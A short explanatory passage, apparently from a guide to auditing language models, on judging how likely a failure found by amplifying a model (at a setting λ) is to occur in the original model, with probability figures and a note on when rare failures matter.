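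An auditor can also calculate the probability of an amplified failure under the original model. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, a stray fragment had a 97% chance of appearing at λ = 3 but a 1 in 10,000 chance at λ = 1. The result is harder to interpret for long answers, because any exact wording is improbable and the original model might express the same failure in many other ways.

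A failure seen under amplification is nearly always possible in the original model too, so the auditor has to find out whether it is likely enough to matter. A harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts would reach many people through a popular chatbot, but for most uses the auditor could safely ignore one that appears once in a trillion.
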